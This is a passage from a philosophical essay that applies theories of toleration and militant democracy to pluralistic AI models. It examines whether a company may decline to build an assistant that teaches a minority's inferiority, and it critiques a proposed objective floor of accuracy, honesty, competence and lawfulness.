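Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist, argued in the 1930s for "militant democracy", in which a democracy restricts the political rights of groups that threaten to overthrow it. He thought nobody could blame a democracy for using, before it was too late, a little of the coercion that its enemies would use without hesitation. Germany adopted this approach after the war, and in January 2024 its Constitutional Court denied public funds to Die Heimat, a far-right party. In 1934 Gustav Radbruch, a jurist who had shared Kelsen's relativism, said he would no longer tolerate opinions that claim to be absolute or that do not respect the rules of democracy. Refusing to tolerate absolute claims goes too far, because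 it would make something like P1 a condition of tolerance, and many people who believe in absolute truths are good democrats.

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman defend Kelsen's conclusion. They argue that any line between democracy's friends and enemies is partly arbitrary, and that those in power can use it against ordinary rivals. West Germany, for example, barred civil servants with far-left sympathies from their profession. Baume and Ragazzoni answer that voters can draw the line democratically, as the Swiss did in 2020 when they extended an anti-racism law to cover sexual orientation. They consider both dangers real, and note that relativism no longer appears in the case against militant democracy. Invernizzi Accetti defends relativism elsewhere, but his article with Zuckerman doesn't mention it.

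Kelsen's own theory gives a reason to limit majorities. He wanted outvoted people to keep the rights that would let them become a majority later, and a majority that abolishes elections takes those rights away. The AI company could likewise refuse to exclude the religious minority, on the grounds that no vote may remove a person's right to take part in the next one. That is a good rule, but it relies on everyone having an equal right to a say, which P1 doesn't establish.

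### What each kind of pluralism has to limit

These philosophers were writing about states that ban and imprison. An AI company that declines a request usually leaves people free to express their views by other means, so it may need less justification than Popper or Rawls required, unless it controls nearly everyone's access to AI. But the company must also decide whether a pluralist AI should produce intolerant opinions as well as tolerate them, a question that tolerant states seldom face.

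An Overton-pluralistic model needs a test of which answers are reasonable. In the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, popularity can be enough for an answer to qualify unless developers add restrictions. Kazeev and Phan list views that would qualify on popularity alone. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and hundreds of millions or more hold views such as support for caste segregation in India.

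A moral test could keep such views out. The philosopher Rainer Forst proposes that reasonable people accept only political principles that they can justify to everyone affected. He also thinks the limit of toleration must be beyond reasonable dispute, because enforcing it would otherwise be intolerant. Besch (2010) argues in *Diversity and the Limits of Liberal Toleration* that Forst's proposal fails this requirement, because reasonable people can reject the idea that acceptability to everyone makes a principle correct. Many moral realists do reject it. Besch seems right, but a developer could drop the requirement and keep the test, since a limit can be well justified even if thoughtful people dispute it.

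For a steerable model, which answers from a requested outlook, the limit on intolerance has to take account of the request's purpose. A novelist may need a convincing speech by a segregationist, but a school could use the same speech to turn its pupils into segregationists. Banning the speech would obstruct the novelist, and allowing it for any purpose would help the school.

A distributionally pluralistic model copies a population's spread of opinion, including any support for segregation, so some of the people segregation would exclude will get answers that endorse it. Kazeev and Phan write that a system that faithfully encodes every group's typical view "gives bias a menu." But researchers studying prejudice need the prejudiced answers, and a model without them would misrepresent the population. Restricting such models to research makes more sense than censoring them and offering them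 to the public.

### A community that asks for an unequal assistant

Suppose a religious community asks the company for an assistant that teaches its members, including children, that people from a neighbouring minority are inferior and should not vote or hold office. The community is peaceful, and the law permits the teaching.

The tolerance argument gives little reason to refuse. P3 concerns users who reject the outlook built into a system, but the adults here have asked for this outlook, and the minority won't be using the assistant. The children haven't chosen it, but they don't choose most of what they learn at home. By P2, the community's outlook has as good a claim as any other. A neutral company would build the assistant and offer to build one for the minority too.

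Popper would let the community argue for its doctrine and expect others to answer. But his warning about movements that forbid their followers to listen to arguments applies to an assistant that never presents the other side. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training made models worse at expressing the opposite outlook even on request, so a member who asked for the minority's case might get a poor version. Rawls would protect the community's freedom unless the community was dangerous, which it might be in a country with weak courts and recent attacks on the minority. On the reciprocity view, a community that denies the minority the standing it claims for itself can't complain if the company refuses. Kelsen would oppose suppressing a peaceful opinion, but that doesn't oblige anyone to help spread it.

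So the company may refuse under any of these views, but none of them fully explains why it should. The most obvious explanation is that the minority's members are the community's equals, and the company would be helping people treat them as if they weren't. This is a first-order moral claim. Leibo and colleagues rely on the widespread condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, but that would not be enough here, because the lessons are not an atrocity.

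The company could still explain the doctrine accurately to anyone who asked and help the community with its prayers, history and accounts. But it should be careful about urging the community to be tolerant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a racist who resists the urge to discriminate. If that counts as tolerance, then the stronger the racist impulses he resists, the more tolerant he is. Asking him only for restraint treats his prejudice as a respectable objection, when he ought to give it up.

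Other requests would be harder to judge. A religion may teach that outsiders will not be saved but not deny them any rights, and a church that ordains only men treats women unequally but may still support their equal rights as citizens. If the company refused to serve either, it would exclude much of the world's religious life. If its rule covered only civil and political standing, the company could serve both and still refuse to teach that the minority should not vote.

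### An objective floor

Kazeev and Phan propose competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as minimum standards, and want developers to state openly that pluralism does not apply to them. A system should refuse if it can't help without breaking one of the last three. They chose the four standards because each has a benchmark other than people's preferences.

| Standard | Benchmark | Does it exclude the community's lessons? |
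|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Reality | Only false claims, such as invented crime figures |
| Competence | Results, judged by the user's goal | No, since the goal is to teach the doctrine |
| Honesty | What the model itself represents as true | Only statements that the model represents as false |
| Lawfulness | Rules that apply predictably and impersonally | Not where the teaching is legal |

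Kazeev and Phan expect the floor to keep AI from endorsing caste segregation, but equal standing is not one of its standards. The claim that a minority should not vote is not a prediction that events could refute, and a government could ban the minority from voting and apply the ban with perfect predictability. Kazeev and Phan treat a disagreement as a legitimate trade-off if no external benchmark makes one side correct and both sides respect the floor. By that rule, whether the minority may vote could be a legitimate trade-off. Kazeev and Phan could reply that societies that exclude people tend to fail, so a competent adviser would warn against exclusion. But exclusion can serve a ruling group well for a long time, and they leave the choice of goal to the user.

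An anti-realist can accept much of the floor. P1 is only about moral outlooks, so it doesn't deny that there are facts about vaccines or bridges. Kazeev and Phan claim only "an objectivity of means, not of ends", because accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any set of goals. However, although this gives people a reason to want accurate information for themselves, it gives a dictator little reason to want his subjects to have an honest assistant.

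Kazeev and Phan concede that honesty and lawfulness would not serve every goal, and they would forbid a kind lie even if an idealised humanity approved of it, which makes honesty more than a means. An anti-realist can still value honesty, as she can value tolerance, but she can't claim it is neutral. They admit that choosing external benchmarks is itself a choice made within a tradition. They are less strict in practice than "non-negotiable" suggests, since they accept that a commercial assistant will help write a persuasive sales pitch, provided it doesn't invent a testimonial.

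A developer who wants to refuse the community's request could add equal standing to the floor. No forecasting score or consistency check could show that it belongs there, so she would have to defend the moral claim that the minority's members matter as much as the community's own. She can do this as a realist or an anti-realist, but either way she may not persuade the community.
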